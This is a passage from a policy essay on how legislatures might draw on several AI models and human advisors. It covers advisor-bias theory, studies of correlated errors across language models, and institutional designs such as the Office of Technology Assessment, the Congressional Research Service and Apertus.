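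Advisors don't have to be exact opposites when a decision has several parts. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that two advisors can usually reveal everything they know about such a decision, however biased they are. Suppose the aide must settle the size of the ambulance fund and the share reserved for the most remote counties. The operators want too large a fund but agree with her about the share, while an association of remote counties wants too large a share but agrees with her about the fund. She should ask the operators about the share and the association about the fund. Lai, Lim and Wang explain that when one advisor is truthful about one part, the other gains a reason to be truthful about the other part.

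These results assume that the advisors want different things and don't coordinate, and that the listener hears both and knows roughly what each one wants. They also assume she can use what she hears, but few aides would choose $75 million after hearing $50 million and $40 million. When Battaglini and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory, people with two opposed advisors did not make significantly better decisions than people with one. Those with one advisor tended to follow the recommendation, which was biased but kept them from large mistakes. Those who heard conflicting recommendations tended to ignore both.

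Experiments on two-part decisions were more encouraging. Lai, Lim and Wang found that people decided better with two advisors than with one. *Communication With Multiple Senders and Multiple Dimensions* reports that competing advisors supplied almost all the information listeners needed, but listeners used it well mainly when the advisors' biases made clear whom to trust.

An aide collecting policy options has an easier task than these participants, because she can list every option instead of choosing between two figures. A second advisor then helps whenever it names an option the first one missed, whatever its motives.

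### Do AI models differ enough?

The risk of being exposed by a rival might make a language model's supplier more honest, though not the model itself. But suppliers that compete for customers may still want similar laws on a question such as who pays for harm caused by AI. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million between them. If suppliers are biased in the same direction, Krishna and Morgan's result suggests that a second supplier's advice adds little.

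On other subjects, a second model helps only if its mistakes and omissions differ from the first one's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when different companies had made them.

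Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. If 20 firms had picked independently, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. With the models, about 20 per cent got none, though some firms will have drawn the same model. An unusual policy option could be missed in the same way, if every model ranked it just too low to mention.

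Following the majority of models can give worse advice than following the best one. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so an aide who collected every answer would nearly always have the right one but would still have to work out which one it was.

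Choosing a different kind of model may do more to avoid shared errors than buying from a second company. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers. On one set of answers, the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's own Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07, but the open-weight models were less accurate.

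Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a much higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three older models on 568 questions. But the method guarantees some of that correlation. It measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so an event nobody could have foreseen makes them all wrong in the same direction.

Correlations between pairs also can't show how often a whole group fails together. If three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them, all three might be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted joint failures directly. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems. This was 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent predicted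 from the correlations between pairs. However, 17 problems is a small number, and policy questions don't have right answers in the way maths problems do.

Policy options are more like open-ended answers, and the evidence on whether models give similar open-ended answers is disputed. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind", in which 25 models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) put almost the same question to 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers, but the other images ranged from pickpockets to glaciers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues conclude in that paper that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, though there may be one.

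Of the 37 images, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. An aide might therefore find more of the missing options by asking one model for 20 ways to save ambulance services than by asking three models for the best way each.

*DOCKET* (2026) tested a task closer to legislative work by comparing comments that models and people wrote on proposed US federal rules. The models' comments addressed 78 to 99 per cent of a proposal's provisions, and people's comments addressed 46 per cent. Models therefore seem less likely than people to skip a provision that is already in the proposal. But people concentrated on the few provisions that mattered to them, while models of every size gave the provisions similar attention, even when told to write as a particular kind of person. Asking a model to play the ambulance company is therefore a poor substitute for consulting a real ambulance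 company.

Models differ more in the range of political views they will express than in their default leanings. *POW* (2025) found that most of 27 models leaned left and liberal by default, but the share of the political spectrum they covered when asked ranged from 1 to 67 per cent. A second model with the same default leaning could still help an aide if it made arguments that the first would not.

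### Three models and one missing option

An example with invented numbers shows why shared gaps matter so much. Suppose each of three models omits a key option, such as the insurance rule for ambulance trips, 10 per cent of the time. If their omissions are independent, all three omit it 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). Now suppose that 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a gap they share, perhaps because the best report on the rule is behind a paywall. All three then omit the option about 8 per cent of the time.

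| Whom the aide consults | Option missing, independent omissions | Option missing, shared gap |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 10% |
| Two models | 1% | 8% |
| Three models | 0.1% | 8% |
| One model and a person who misses the option half the time | 5% | 5% |

The person in the last row is far less thorough than any of the models, but her omissions are independent of theirs. When the models all omit the same thing, adding her therefore helps more than adding two more models. She could be a county official or a lobbyist with something to gain from the insurance rule.

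The size of the shared gap on policy questions is unknown. The options audit proposed earlier could measure it by counting the options that several models all missed.

### One office, one model

Several models help only if an office consults more than one. A member will probably prefer a model that agrees with her. If Republican offices choose one model and Democratic offices another, each office will still get advice from only one. The two slants might offset each other in a vote, but each member would decide with less information than she could have had, and no office would learn from its model about an option that both models omit.

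Access rules can narrow the choice further. Under the memo published by 404 Media, each Senate employee gets one free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT, in addition to Copilot. Copilot runs largely on OpenAI's models, so an employee who picks ChatGPT may have two closely related tools, while one who picks Gemini gets models from two developers. An office could get more variety at no cost if its aides chose different licences and asked each tool the same question before starting an important bill.

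### Advisors that a legislature could control

Legislatures have older ways to ensure someone looks for what an advisor left out, and some are now building their own AI tools.

| Design | Who controls it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate majority and minority committee staff | Each party's members on the committee | Part of the committee's budget |
| Balanced federal advisory committees | The agency or official that appoints the members | More than $300 million a year in the mid-2010s, for about 1,000 committees |
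| Office of Technology Assessment (1972–1995) | A board of 12 legislators, balanced between the parties | $22 million a year at closure, or $45 million in today's money |
| Congressional Research Service | Its director, under the Librarian of Congress | About $136 million in fiscal 2024 |
| AI tools run by a parliament, as in Italy and France | The parliament's leaders and administration | – |
| Apertus, a Swiss public model | Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | Mainly time on a public supercomputer |

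Separate party staffs come closest to the opposed advisors described in the theory. House rules let the minority on a standing committee choose up to 10 of the committee's 30 core professional staff, and these aides have a strong incentive to look for what the majority's memo omits. But the chair controls most of the committee's budget. Where both parties want to please the same industry, neither side's aides have much reason to raise an option the industry dislikes. If both sides ask the same chatbot, they may also start from the same list of options.

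The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise the executive branch to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The Act doesn't cover AI tools that Congress buys, but a legislature could adopt a similar rule for them. The Act's weakness is that the official who appoints the members also decides what counts as balance, and judges have disagreed about whether courts can review that decision. An official buying AI tools could likewise claim balance by choosing three companies whose models omit the same options. A better rule would be based on which options the models omit, not on the number of suppliers.

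The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress its own source of technical advice, producing about 750 reports in 23 years. The reports typically set out several policy options and their likely consequences without recommending one. A chatbot's omissions could do the most harm in this kind of work. The office was still open to influence, since committee leaders requested many of its studies, subject to board approval, and its advisory panels included people from the industries it studied.

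Republicans closed the office in 1995, after winning both chambers, as part of Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. Critics complained that its reports took too long and duplicated other agencies' work. Some conservatives had distrusted it ever since it questioned President Reagan's missile defence plans in the 1980s. The balanced board made it hard for one party to control the office, but a majority could still abolish it.

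Germany kept its equivalent, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch, according to Transformer. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that reviving the American one would now cost closer to $100 million a year. That is about a ninth of what the House budgets for members' offices. The Government Accountability Office took over part of the role in 2019 with a science and technology team that has since grown from 49 staff to more than 100.

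The Congressional Research Service can already check a model's list of options. It works in confidence and does not recommend policies. But it depends on the Congress it advises, and members can pressure it. In 2012, after Senate Republicans objected, it withdrew a report that had found no clear link between lower top tax rates and economic growth, then reissued it a few months later. The president can also influence the service indirectly, because he appoints the Librarian of Congress, who oversees it. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden.

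*Approaching the integration of large language models in the parliamentary workspace* (von Lucke, 2025) describes three main options for parliaments that want their own AI advisor. They can use an outside provider, run a model themselves or train one on parliamentary data. Italy's Chamber of Deputies presented three tools in July 2025: one for legislative research, one to help deputies write amendments and one to answer the public's questions about deputies' work. The French National Assembly developed tools in-house and, according to the IPU, runs those that handle non-public information on its own servers.

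A parliament that runs its own tool can keep a committee's plans from AI companies, write the system prompt, and decide when to update the model. But if a company trained the underlying model, any preferences and gaps from that training remain. The parliament's leaders could also steer the tool, for example by having it describe the government's bills favourably. Opposition members would be better protected if they could read the system prompt and had to approve any change to it.

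A public model would also let outsiders examine how it was trained. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, along with its training code and documentation that lets others reconstruct its training data, so researchers can look for the sources of a slant. They can't do this with ChatGPT. The institutions that made Apertus also have much less commercial interest in AI law than OpenAI or Google. But they depend on government money, and a government could press them to change the model.

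Openness doesn't fill gaps in the training data either. The makers of Apertus left out websites that ask AI developers not to collect their pages, and this could produce the same kind of gap that researchers blamed for chatbots' voting advice in Japan.

Apertus is also much less capable than the leading commercial models, so few aides would want to rely on it alone. It might be more useful as a second advisor. The errors of leading and open-weight models have a low correlation, which suggests that a public model could catch some things a better one misses, though that finding comes from judging answers, not policy advice.

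A legislature could combine several of these designs. An office with a balanced board could ask a leading commercial model and an open model on its own servers about each major policy question, then pool the options they suggest. Both parties' aides and outside groups could add to the list before a committee drafted anything, and neither party could delete an entry. If both models omitted the insurance rule, a hospital lobbyist or county official could still add it. The majority could ignore the list or abolish the office, but other members and reporters would see it happen.
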